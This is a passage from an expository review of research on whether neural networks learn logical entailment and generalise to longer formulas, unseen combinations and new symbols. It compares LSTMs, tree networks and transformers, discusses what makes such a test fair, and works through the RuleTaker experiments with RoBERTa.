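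Bowman and his co-authors reasoned that a network's accuracy should fall abruptly just past the training limit if it relies on familiar sentence structures, but decline slowly if it has learned how to combine parts. By this standard, the LSTM's result depends on the length of the formulas it was trained on. When the LSTM was trained on formulas with up to four connectives, its accuracy fell by 10 points between four and five connectives, compared with 4.4 points for the network with the next largest drop. When it was trained on up to six, its accuracy fell by only 3 points, and it did better on longer formulas than the best tree network trained on up to three.

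The larger training sets also contained longer formulas, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the extra data or the longer formulas helped. The researchers also varied the amount of data while keeping the limit at six. The LSTM's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the tree networks' but stayed lower throughout, and the researchers judged that more data was unlikely to change this. The longer formulas therefore probably contributed a good deal to the smaller drop in accuracy past the limit.

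Bowman and colleagues conclude that an LSTM can learn to use recursive structure without having it built in, but learns less efficiently than a tree network. They did not test attention and saw no reason it should help or harm a network's ability to track structure.

### Recurrence against attention

In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) compared an LSTM with a transformer on this language. They generated 60,000 formula pairs with one to twelve connectives and used 80% of them for training. Both networks encoded the two formulas separately, and the researchers tuned each network's number of layers, width, dropout and learning rate. All the bag-of-words models they tried scored below 59%.

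The LSTM and the transformer did about equally well when trained on formulas of all lengths. When they were trained only on formulas with up to six connectives, the LSTM was more accurate on longer ones. Tran and his co-authors conclude that recurrence, which means updating a memory step by step, is important for handling hierarchical structure. Based on a related test on English grammar, they suggest that an LSTM learns the structure of its input better because it must compress everything it has read so far into one vector.

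However, the LSTM also did better than the transformer on formulas of six or fewer connectives in that second experiment. Restricting the length had also made the training set smaller, and the transformer may have needed more examples. If so, the smaller training set would explain part of its deficit on longer formulas.

Shen and colleagues next tried a transformer but could not get it to learn the task at all. It scored 51% at seven connectives, because it had learned only how common each relation is. They suggested that the problem might be intrinsic to attention and cited similar results from Tran and his co-authors, although that group's transformer had matched the LSTM when it trained on all lengths. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, showed that the problem was not intrinsic to attention by training an ordinary transformer,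 with a newer way of marking the positions of symbols, that scored 91% at seven connectives.

Since several groups have now trained on up to six connectives and tested on seven to twelve, their results can be set side by side. The networks include several intermediate designs:

- An ordered LSTM, from *Ordered Neurons* (2018), organises its memory so that erasing a high-level part also erases everything below it.
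- Ordered Memory, the design that Shen and his co-authors propose, keeps a stack of partly processed subformulas and learns when to merge them.
- A Universal Transformer applies one layer over and over, and a learned rule decides when to stop. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Universal Transformer*, add a choice among specialised subnetworks at each repetition.
- The Neural Data Router also repeats one layer, but each position favours the nearest relevant symbol and can leave its own vector unchanged. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, compare it with a continuous recursive network, which learns the order in which to merge neighbours and removes the symbols it has dealt with.
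- S4D, which *Recursion in Recursion* (2023) tests, is a simplified recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions.

The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of connectives.

| Network | How it combines symbols | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree network | receives the parse | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| TreeLSTM | receives the parse | 94 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 86 |
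| Ordered Memory | learns a tree | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| Continuous recursive network | learns a tree | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| LSTM | left to right | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Ordered LSTM | left to right | 91 | 87 | 85 | 81 | 78 | 75 |
| S4D | both directions | – | 88 | 79 | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Transformer, 2019 | fixed layers | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Transformer, 2024 | fixed layers | 91 | 81 | 73 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
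| Universal Transformer, 2024 | one layer repeated | 77 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 50 | 47 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer | one layer repeated | 98 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Neural Data Router | one layer repeated | 94 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 78 | 74 |

The groups used different settings, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences support what Tran and his co-authors observed about length. Even the well-trained transformer, which starts slightly ahead of the LSTM, is 15 points behind it on formulas with twelve connectives.

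Recurrence is a poor explanation for this, though. The Universal Transformer is recurrent in that it repeats a layer, yet it does worse than the ordinary transformer at every length. S4D, which is recurrent along the sequence, declines almost as steeply as the transformer. Tan and colleagues interpret their good results as confirming the importance of recurrence, and they found that their network uses more repetitions on formulas with more connectives. But their network also has the specialised subnetworks, and the other Universal Transformer's results show that repetition isn't enough.

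The networks that stay above 90% all merge the parts of a formula in a tree-like order, whether they receive the tree or learn it. This order suits the task. In "not (p or (q and r))", the network has to evaluate the "and" before the "or", and the "or" before the "not". Ray Chowdhury and Caragea argue that a network for such problems should be able to work in any order, keep some vectors unchanged until they are needed, and take more steps when the nesting is deeper. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and no gate for keeping vectors unchanged. Extra steps alone don't help much. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea ran the Neural Data Router with 30 repetitions after training it with 15, its accuracy at twelve connectives fell from 73.9% to 72.6%.

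A formula with more connectives is also longer and usually more deeply nested, so counting connectives doesn't separate the effects of length and depth. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) separated them in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, using strings of nested brackets in which the network must predict which brackets could come next. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. With two types of bracket and nesting limited to ten levels, the LSTM got 96.0% of strings of 102 to 150 symbols completely right, and the transformer got 36.3%. When they instead increased the depth and kept the length range the same, both networks declined gradually, and the transformer did somewhat better.

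So an LSTM's advantage may have more to do with length than with hierarchy, the property Tran and colleagues set out to test. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the transformer fails on longer strings because they contain position signals that were absent from training. Their strings were brackets, and nobody has published a test that separates length from hierarchy for the seven entailment relations. Such a test would be worthwhile because a problem with marking positions and an inability to combine nested parts require different remedies.

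### Sentences with "all" and "some"

Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, used short sentences such as "all Germans love all Romans" instead of formulas. They labelled each pair of sentences with the logical relation between them, using first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with "all" and "some". The labels also depend on stated facts about the words, such as that all Romans are Italians. To find the labels, an automatic theorem prover searched for proofs, and when it ran out of time, a second program searched for countermodels.

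The group trained on just under 30,000 pairs with the same seven labels and tested on about 5,000 new pairs. "Siamese" means that one network encodes both sentences. The average test accuracies were:

| Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 51.3 |
| Plain tree network | 81.7 |
| Tensor tree network | 94.1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 87.3 |
| LSTM | 94.6 |
| GRU | 96.0 |

Here the recurrent networks match or beat the tree networks, the opposite of what Bowman and his co-authors found. This is probably because the sentences' parses vary little, so knowing the parse is not much of an advantage. The sentences all have the pattern "all/some, noun, verb, all/some, noun", with "not" allowed in four places.

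The main test is also easier than it looks. With five nouns and four verbs, the language has only 6,400 sentences, although these form about 41 million pairs. The training pairs contain nearly 60,000 sentences, counting repeats, so each distinct sentence should occur about nine times on average. Nearly every test sentence had therefore appeared in training in a different pair. The scores show that the networks can relate familiar sentences in new pairs, but not that they can interpret new sentences.

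The length tests are more informative, because they use sentences that never occurred in training. A sentence without "not" has five words, and one with all four possible "not"s has nine. Mul and Zuidema trained on sentences of five, seven and eight words and tested on sentences of six and nine. The GRU scored 90.4% and the LSTM 88.8%, but a simple recurrent network, which lacks the gates that control what the other two keep in memory, scored 28.8%. When they trained on sentences of five to seven words and tested on sentences of eight and nine, all the networks did badly.

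These two experiments both train on 11 of the 16 ways to place "not" in a sentence and test on the other five. Most sentences in the successful test have six words, which is between lengths the network has seen, so handling them requires interpolation. The failed test requires extrapolation because every sentence is longer than any in training.

The networks in the successful test seem to have extrapolated somewhat too. If the test sentences were an even sample, about 36% of the pairs had at least one nine-word sentence. The overall error rate was about 10%, so the networks must have got most of these pairs right. They had trained on sentences with three "not"s and mostly handled a fourth correctly, whereas in the failed test they had never seen more than two. Similarly, the performance of Bowman and his co-authors' LSTM dropped much less just past the training limit when that limit was higher.

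Mul and Zuidema argue that their results rule out a "memorize-and-interpolate" account, in which networks store examples and generalise only locally. The 90% score does rule out the possibility that the networks only memorised sentences. But Mul and Zuidema also say that a perfectly compositional model should handle any number of negations once it has seen "not" in each permitted place. Training on sentences of five to seven words meets that condition, and the networks still failed. They could apply what they learned about "not" to new combinations near the training examples, but they did not learn a rule that applies however often the word occurs.

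### Words the network has never seen

Unlike a new variable in a formula, a new word has a meaning that affects the label. A network can't learn from logic alone that adoring someone is like loving them, so it needs another source for this information. Mul and Zuidema used GloVe vectors, which summarise how often words appear near each other in large amounts of text, and kept them fixed while training the GRU. They then replaced words in the test sentences with words that had never appeared in training.

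| Original word | Replacement | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| children | kids | 98.3 | 91.9 |
| love | adore | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| fear | dread | 97.2 | 91.3 |
| hate | detest | 97.4 | 48.2 |
| Germans | Polish | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Germans | Dutch | 96.8 | 78.3 |
| Germans | Spanish | 96.8 | 62.9 |

The last three replacements are not synonyms, but they have the same relations to the other nouns as the words they replace, so every label stays correct. For example, the Spanish, like the Germans, are Europeans and not Italians.

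Mul and Zuidema point out that closeness between vectors doesn't explain which replacements work, since "detest" is about as close to "hate" as "adore" is to "love". They take this to mean that the network recognises something less trivial than similarity when it succeeds. But the network could still be interpolating. Training divides the space of word vectors into regions that the network treats differently, and its success with a new word depends on which region the word falls into. A fairly distant word can fall in the right region while a closer one falls just outside it.

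The larger replacements fit this reading. When Mul and Zuidema replaced all five nouns with related ones, such as "Parisians" for "Romans" and "French" for "Italians", accuracy was still 86.7%. It fell to 59.0% when they switched to an unrelated subject, with rabbits, rodents, cats, mammals and pets. It was 56.3% for religious groups and 58.2% for Americans. They note that these scores are well above chance for seven labels, but the model that only sums word vectors had reached 51.3% on the original sentences. The five categories were related in the same way in every case, and the logic of "all", "some" and "not" didn't change. The errors may therefore come from misjudging how the new words relate rather than from faulty inference, but accuracy on the final label isn't enough to tell which.

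## Held-out combinations and what makes a test fair

Tests with new words or longer formulas still use patterns of inference that the network saw in training. Some researchers have removed a whole pattern from the training data, for instance every pair that sets "some" against "no", to see whether a network can work it out from the rest. Networks often fail these tests. How much that counts against them depends on whether the remaining examples determine the right answer, and in some well-known tests they don't.

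### Leaving out a pattern of inference

For *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, Bowman wrote about 12,000 pairs of very short sentences, such as "some dog bark" and "no dog bark", and labelled them with the seven relations. The pairs fall into about 200 small sets. The pairs in each set follow one pattern, share one label and differ in at most one word. A tensor tree network trained on 85% of every set labelled all the remaining pairs correctly.

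Bowman then chose three target sets and withheld more and more of the related data. The mildest condition removes only the target set. The next removes every set with the same pattern, so "some dog mobile" and "no dog mobile" go too. The harshest removes every pair in which the two quantifiers meet. Accuracy on the target sets, in percent, was:

| Target set | Correct relation | Only this set withheld | Whole pattern withheld | Quantifier pair withheld |
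|---|---|---|---|---|
| most x bark / no x bark | alternation | 100 | 100 | 93.6 |
| two x bark / all x bark | independence | 0 | 100 | 94.7 |
| some x bark / no x bark | negation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are extreme partly because the pairs in a set are nearly identical, so the network tends to get them all right or all wrong. Withholding more data raised one score from 0 to 100%, which suggests that individual results here are somewhat arbitrary.

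However, the network consistently failed on pairs of "some" and "no". It nearly always answered alternation, meaning the two sentences are never both true, when the correct label was negation, meaning exactly one is true. Bowman argues that without any pairs of "some" and "no" in the data, MacCartney and Manning's system can't derive negation either, only alternation. So in the harshest condition, the network gave the strongest answer that its training data supported. That argument doesn't apply to the mildest condition, where the network scored 0% even though the training data still contained "some dog mobile" and "no dog mobile" with the correct label.

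In *Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?*, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used a later dataset of the same kind, with 800 sentences made from ten quantifiers, five nouns and four verbs. Their plain tree network labelled every training pair and about 99% of new pairs correctly. They doubted that this meant much, because a random split leaves most test pairs with a close neighbour in the training data. A network that has learned the label for "all warthogs walk" and "some mammals move" can label "all turtles walk" and "some reptiles move" just by swapping the animals.

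Veldhoen and Zuidema found a pattern with no similar examples in the dataset, De Morgan's laws for quantifiers. "All hippos bark" is equivalent to "no hippos not bark", and "not all hippos bark" to "some hippos not bark". The dataset includes only pairs with a definite label, and the labelling procedure unintentionally excluded these. It works through one edit at a time, and after changing "all" to "no" and inserting "not", it no longer has enough information to determine a definite relation. Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote out all 160 of these pairs, and their network classified them as equivalent no more often than chance.

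Veldhoen and Zuidema also projected the network's sentence vectors onto a plane. Negating a verb often moved or mirrored the vectors in a regular way, so the network had learned something general about "not". Equivalence had no such regular form, and each of De Morgan's laws corresponded to a different shift. They conclude that the network generalises locally, across nouns and verbs, but not globally, across quantifiers, and they leave the question in their title open.

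The plots are decent evidence for that conclusion, but the 160 pairs are not. In the training data, the label "equivalence" applied only to a sentence paired with itself. A model that used it only for identical sentences would get every training pair right but all 160 wrong. Bowman's 2013 data did include pairs like "all puppy bark" and "no puppy not bark", and after training on some of them, the network classified every new example of the pattern correctly. Mul and Zuidema later avoided this gap in the training data by using a theorem prover to label the pairs.

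### When the training data settle the answer

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines what makes such a test fair. It treats the correct answer as the result of a calculation up a tree, where each node applies a function to the values below it. The definition relies on a hypothetical learner that receives the tree and, for every training example, the correct value at every node. This learner only memorises what each function returned for each input. A training set is fair if the learner then gets everything right, which is guaranteed if the training examples include every input that each function can receive.

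Their illustration uses "implies", "not" and a dummy operator, here called "same", that leaves a truth value as it is. This gives eight sentences, four of which are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Value of the right-hand side | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| true implies same(false) | false | false |
| true implies not(false) | true | true |
| false implies not(true) | false | true |
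| false implies same(true) | true | true |

The training data here apply "not" and "same" to both truth values, and "implies" to all four combinations. The learner can therefore work out "true implies not(true)", which is not in the training data. The third row shows that "not(true)" is false, and the first row shows that "true implies false" is false, so the whole sentence is false. The other three test sentences can be worked out the same way. If we delete the third row, however, nothing in the data rules out a "not" that always returns true.

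The middle column matters because a learner that sees only the last column can fit the training data with the wrong rule. For example, the rule "false exactly when the sentence begins with 'true implies same'" fits all four training sentences but gets two of the four test sentences wrong, because it makes "true implies not(true)" true and "true implies same(true)" false. A fair training set therefore guarantees that the task is possible for a learner that knows the tree and the intermediate values, but other learners may end up with a different rule.

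Geiger and colleagues class Bowman's two harsher conditions and the De Morgan test as unfair by this definition, because each removes every example in which a particular pair of quantifiers acts on some relation. They don't include Bowman's mildest condition, and of these early results, its zero scores still look most like a failure to learn.

### Standard networks on fair quantifier data

Geiger and colleagues then built a test that is fair but still difficult. Its sentences resemble "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", with "some", "every", "no" or "not every" in the two quantifier positions and an optional "not" before the verb. Each noun, verb, adjective and adverb position has a hundred possible made-up words, and there are more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs. Words in corresponding positions are either identical or unrelated, except that one sentence may lack an adjective or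 adverb that the other has. The difficulty therefore comes almost entirely from how the quantifiers and negations interact.

A theorem prover sorted the pairs into entailment, contradiction and neutral, and the group sampled equal numbers of each. The 500,000 training pairs show each function every input, but with as little repetition as possible. To supply the intermediate values, the group also trained each network to label the relations between corresponding phrases, such as "happily kicks" and "kicks". Average accuracies over five runs, in percent, were:

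| Network | How it handles the two sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | separately | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Plain tree network | separately | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM | separately | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | one sequence, word-by-word attention | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Joint tree network | together, node by node | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| Joint tensor tree network | together, node by node | 99.9 | 90.3 |

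With three equally common labels, guessing would score 33%, so the four standard networks learned something, but not much. Geiger and colleagues point out that in this language an entailment always has an even number of negative words ("no", "not every" and "not") across the two sentences, and a contradiction always has an odd number. A rule that answers "entailment" for every even count and "contradiction" for every odd one would therefore get only the neutral pairs wrong. It would score 67%, well above the average of each of the four networks.

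The two LSTMs failed differently. The plain one fitted its training data almost perfectly but could not generalise to the test. The one with attention never fitted its training data properly, so its test score is weaker evidence about generalisation.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to architecture. A network that reads the sentences separately must encode each as one vector, and only its last two hidden layers can relate them. A joint tree network compares "tall kid" with "tall kid", then one verb phrase with the other, and so on up the tree. At each step it only has to represent which of the seven relations holds, and it can discard the words. An LSTM with attention can match words across the sentences, but it can't repeat the matching at each level of the tree. When they doubled the size of the vectors, the standard networks did no better, which fits this explanation.

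The joint networks' scores need the same caveat as PossibleWorldNet's, because these networks also receive the tree that aligns the two sentences and makes the task solvable by memorisation. The simple memorising learner solves the test perfectly, while the better joint network still gets one pair in ten wrong. Every network failed the hardest version without the intermediate labels, but that version is unfair by the group's own definition.

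The study doesn't include a transformer. Its explanation for the LSTM with attention wouldn't directly apply to one, because a transformer repeats attention in every layer and so could, in principle, compare larger and larger phrases.

### Putting "not" in front of a new operator

Langedijk and colleagues included transformers in their experiments, in which networks read a formula and write out truth values that make it true. They trained each architecture seven more times, each time leaving out one combination of symbols, such as "not" applied directly to "or". For the negated operators, they rewrote formulas instead of deleting them, so "not (a and b)" became "(not a) or (not b)", which is true in the same situations. The training set therefore kept its size and its range of correct answers.

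The test set contained 8,301 short formulas, built from templates so that the held-out combination usually affects the answer. Networks trained on all combinations got at least 97.5% right, while random guessing would get 26%. In the LSTM version, an LSTM reads the formula but a transformer still writes the answer.

Several of the omissions did little harm. Networks that had never seen "not b" could negate b, and networks that had never seen "if and only if" applied to a negated part could handle that too. The graph network had some trouble with "exclusive or" inside "and", where it scored 76% on longer formulas. The serious failures came when a network met "not" in front of an operator for the first time. This is how the networks did on the simplest such formulas:

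| Formula, with its combination missing from training | Plain transformer | Transformer with tree positions | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (a and b) | wrong | right | right | right |
| not (a exclusive-or b) | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| not (a or b) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

For "not (a and b)", the plain transformer set both variables to true, which is the correct answer for "a and b". To check whether this was typical, the group deleted the "not" and compared the outputs. The plain transformer was the most likely to behave as if the "not" weren't there, and the graph network and the LSTM were the least likely. Accuracy on formulas without the missing combination stayed the same, so each network could still handle "or", as well as "not" elsewhere.

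The rows aren't equally hard. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy "not (a and b)", but only one satisfies "not (a or b)", so a guess is much more likely to be right for the first formula. Even so, the LSTM also solved a nested formula, "not ((a exclusive-or b) exclusive-or e)", that the graph network and the transformer with tree positions got wrong. Langedijk and colleagues take the LSTM's results as a sign that recurrence helps with this sort of generalisation.

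The training formulas apply "not" to both true and false parts, and "or" to every combination of truth values, so they satisfy the main condition that Geiger and colleagues set for a fair test. But the networks never receive the values of the parts, only an assignment for the whole formula. A network could fit the data by learning one meaning of "not" for variables and another for each operator, and the transformer seems to have done something like that.

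I still count this as a failure of learning, the clearest among these tests. The "not b" experiment also withheld the intermediate values and removed a pair of neighbouring symbols, yet the networks generalized to the missing pair. They evidently learned a general concept of a variable but not an equally general concept of negation.

### A missing row of the truth table

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied the opposite case, in which the training data clearly do not settle the answer. They wanted to know which of the many functions that fit the data a network ends up with. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, then "p if and only if q" is simply the product pq. Now suppose that p and q are never both false in training:

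| p | q | pq | p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never shown) | 1 | −3 |

The two formulas agree on the three rows shown to the network. On the missing row, pq is positive and p + q − 1 is negative, so a network that learned the second formula would answer "false", just as if it had learned "p and q". Logic can't determine the missing value, because "if and only if" and "and" have the same values on the other three rows.

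Abbe and colleagues found that transformers tend towards the lowest-degree formula that fits the training data, which is the one that avoids multiplying many variables together. They proved this for some simpler networks and observed it in experiments with transformers. Another of their examples is a majority vote among three people, where the first two never both vote no in training. When both do vote no, the lowest-degree formula follows the third voter, so it is wrong half the time. The group does not call this a defect, and says nobody can expect a network to do well on such inputs without some incentive to.

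It is possible to supply one, as Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, did by changing the attention mask. The group adds a term to the scores from which a transformer computes its attention weights:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

QKᵀ/√d is the matrix of usual attention scores, softmax turns them into weights that sum to 1, and σ maps each entry of the mask M to a number between 0 and 1. Since the logarithm of that number is never positive, the mask can only weaken connections. The group sets the mask's starting values by hand to favour the connections the task needs, and training can then adjust those values. Over five runs, average accuracy on the unseen inputs rose from 0% to 100% for the product pq, from 60% to 100% for the three-way majority, and from 4% to 99% for a sum of products of three neighbouring variables.

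A mask with random or uniform starting values gave no consistent improvement, so the extra parameters weren't responsible for the earlier improvement. Building the same pattern into the starting values of Q and K also mostly failed, because training erased it. These results show that a transformer can represent and retain the intended functions, so the earlier errors didn't come from a limit of the architecture.

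The mask supplies information that the examples lack, so these results are not evidence that a transformer can learn these functions from the data. If the intended function had been "p and q", the three visible rows would have been the same, and the same masked network would have learned the same thing from them and answered the missing row incorrectly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their prior knowledge of the task as "in effect an oracle assumption".

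### Symbols that never occurred in training

Testing a model on new variable names also raises the question of fairness, because entailment doesn't depend on names, but no training example contains the new ones. *To See the Unseen* tests new names using facts and definite clauses. A ten-layer transformer learns to write out the steps of forward chaining and then say whether a queried statement is true. The vocabulary has 100 extra symbols that appear only in the test, either as the query alone or in place of every variable.

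A standard transformer did well with familiar symbols but failed both of these tests, partly because it had trouble copying unfamiliar ones. To apply "if A then U", the network must output U as a new fact, but it learned in training never to produce U. It skipped the symbol or wrote a familiar one instead.

The study also identifies a less obvious cause. One might expect an unused symbol to keep the random vector it started with. In this transformer, however, the same vectors serve for reading symbols and for choosing which symbol to write, so training keeps changing all of them, including those of symbols that never occur. As a result, the unused vectors drift together until they are almost identical. For ordinary gradient descent, the paper proves that each training step changes the distance between two unused vectors by at most this factor:

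1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of weight decay (a standard technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step), r is the maximum length of the network's final internal vector, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either unused symbol. As the network learns that these symbols never come next, p approaches 0. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the factor is below 1 and the distance shrinks with every step. The proof can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also moved closer together without weight decay in the experiments, which used a different training method.

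If a network can't distinguish the variables U1 and U2, it represents "if U1 then U2" almost the same way as "if U1 then U1", so it can't answer correctly however well it reasons.

The group tested remedies for each of the two causes. It first added an attention block that passes the vectors of input symbols straight to the output, so that the network can easily copy a symbol it has never written. With this block and 9,600 different symbols in the training problems, the network handled problems with one unseen symbol. With 600 or 2,400 symbols, it could do so early in training but later lost the ability. The block alone didn't help when all the symbols were new, whatever the size of the vocabulary, because the vectors were still too alike. When the group froze all the vectors at their random starting values, every version of the network generalised to problems made entirely of new symbols,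 and those with the copying block did so more accurately. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the network had the copying block or was trained on enough different symbols.

Freezing the vectors doesn't change the training problems or their answers, so the examples must have been enough to learn a procedure that doesn't depend on names. The standard transformer's failure is therefore poor evidence that it hadn't learned to chain rules together. This also casts some doubt on renaming tests in general, at least when the new names are symbols the network has never processed.

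The same thing happens in large pretrained models, though less severely. Google's open Gemma 3 models reserve 99 unused symbols for developers. In the smallest model, the vectors for these symbols have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.09 for symbols in ordinary use. In the largest model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When trained on logic problems, the smallest model reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the variables were letters or English adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps if they were the reserved symbols.

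## Facts and rules in English: the 2020 experiment of Clark and colleagues

In 2020, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI gave RoBERTa, a BERT-style transformer, a list of facts and rules in simple English and trained it to judge whether a further statement was true. It reached 99% accuracy, whereas two years earlier the transformer of Evans and colleagues had scored near chance on a different kind of problem, pairs of formulas. RoBERTa also handled questions that needed longer chains of rules than its training questions did. It did less well on altered problems, though, and part of its success came from its earlier training on ordinary text. Researchers still use the data, known as RuleTaker.

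### The task

Here is one of the problems, cut down and slightly reworded:

- The rabbit eats the bald eagle.
- The dog is furry.
- Anyone who eats the bald eagle but does not eat the rabbit is furry.
- Anyone who is furry likes the cat.

The correct answers follow the closed-world assumption, so they often differ from classical entailment:

| Statement | Answer in the data | Classically entailed? |
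|---|---|---|
| The dog likes the cat | true | yes |
| The rabbit likes the cat | true | no |
| The bald eagle likes the cat | false | no |
| The bald eagle does not like the cat | true | no |

The answer about the rabbit depends on negation as failure. Nothing proves that the rabbit eats the rabbit, so the condition "does not eat the rabbit" counts as met. The rabbit is therefore furry and likes the cat. These conclusions don't follow in classical logic, because there is a countermodel in which the rabbit eats itself, isn't furry and doesn't like the cat, and all the facts and rules still hold.

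Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this convention can give unintuitive results. Given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", their model predicts that the car is not working, because nothing in the input proves that the car has gas.

### Making the problems

A program generated each rulebase at random, with up to 16 facts and up to 9 rules. Half of the rulebases describe people ("Alan is blue"), and half describe animals that also chase, like or eat each other. Half of each kind include negation. A rule has one or two conditions and at most one variable, such as "someone". Templates then turned the facts and rules into English.

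The program derived everything that followed from each rulebase and discarded rulebases that led to contradictions or used negation as failure circularly. For example, the rules "if not p then q" and "if not q then p" don't determine which of p and q is true.

The program controlled reasoning depth by keeping a rulebase only if at least one conclusion needed the target depth. Clark and colleagues made five datasets this way, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Each has 100,000 questions, 70% of them for training, and no rulebase appears in both training and test. Since the rules change from problem to problem, a network can't succeed by memorising particular rules.

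For a maximum depth of d, each rulebase gets up to 4(d + 1) questions, in equal numbers of four kinds:

- a provable statement (true)
- the negation of a provable statement (false)
- an unprovable statement (false)
- the negation of an unprovable statement (true)

This balances the answers, and a "not" in the statement does not help predict the label. In rulebases without negation, a network that answered by classical entailment would get the last kind wrong, about a quarter of the questions.

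The original data has minor inconsistencies in its handling of negation. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) fixed these and added a version in which "unknown" is a possible answer.

### Deeper proofs than in training

RoBERTa reads the facts, rules and statement as one text and produces a single number, which counts as "true" if it is above zero. Clark and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and tested all five on questions up to depth 5. These are the accuracies in percent:

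| Depth of the question | Number of questions | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
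| All | 20,192 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

The model trained on depth 0 only had to look up whether a statement was among the facts. At depth 5, it scored 11.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned to label a statement false, and its negation true, if the statement was not among the facts. Both answers are wrong when the statement can be proved using the rules.

Clark and colleagues point out that most of the deep questions are about provable statements. This is a side effect of how they measured depth. For an unprovable statement, they counted the steps until the shallowest attempt at a proof fails, which is usually early.

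The table supports this explanation. The lookup model made between about 1,780 and 1,920 errors at each depth from 1 to 5, even though the number of questions more than halves over that range. We would expect this if the model got nearly all the provable statements wrong and nearly everything else right, because the generator chose roughly equal numbers of provable statements for each depth.

The model trained up to depth 2 also scored below chance at depth 5, with 37.2%, so it too must have judged many provable statements false. Training up to depth 3 raised the score to 97.6%. Clark and colleagues conclude that models generalise better when they train on deeper inferences. However, depth 3 isn't a general threshold, since BERT trained up to depth 2 scored 90.6% on the whole test, compared with 83.9% for RoBERTa with the same training.

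The successful model was tested at most two steps beyond its training depth, on problems from the same generator as its training data. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) shows that the generator matters, using a task in which models judged whether a set of English sentences was inconsistent. A RoBERTa model trained on specially constructed chains of two to six steps did just as well on constructed chains of up to ten, but models trained on constructed problems did poorly on randomly generated ones.

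Depth 5 is also no longer considered deep. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) calls such depths shallow and reports that language models fail on simple proof chains beyond depth 10. The RuleTaker data is still useful for testing new designs. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes a transformer that repeats the same block until a learned rule stops it. With only 5,000 training examples, it scored 97.6% and repeated the block 5.2 times on average.

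### Taking away a sentence that the proof needs

If every proof of "the dog likes the cat" uses the sentence "the dog is furry", a model's answer should depend on that sentence. To test for this, Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 provable statements from test rulebases without negation and removed each sentence of the rulebase in turn. They counted a sentence as critical only if every proof used it. This definition matters because some conclusions can be proved in more than one way. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2023) report in *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* that about 20% of the RuleTaker examples include such a conclusion.

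When the removed sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer more than 99% of the time. When the sentence was critical, the statement no longer had a proof, so the answer should have changed from "true" to "false". It did so in only 16,654 of 20,549 cases, or 81%.

Accuracy over all the removals was 96.3%, but a model that always answered "true" would have scored 82%, because most of the removed sentences were irrelevant. The 81% accuracy for critical sentences is a better measure of whether the model's answers depend on the whole proof, and they usually but not always do.

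This result also bears on the group's claim that transformers can "reliably emulate the i/o behavior of a formal reasoner". They leave open whether this is reasoning, and even what reasoning would mean for a neural network, but their less careful conclusion is that machines can be trained to reason over language in a restricted setting. The accuracies on new problems support the claim about emulation, but a formal reasoner would have changed its answer every time a critical sentence was removed, and the model did not.

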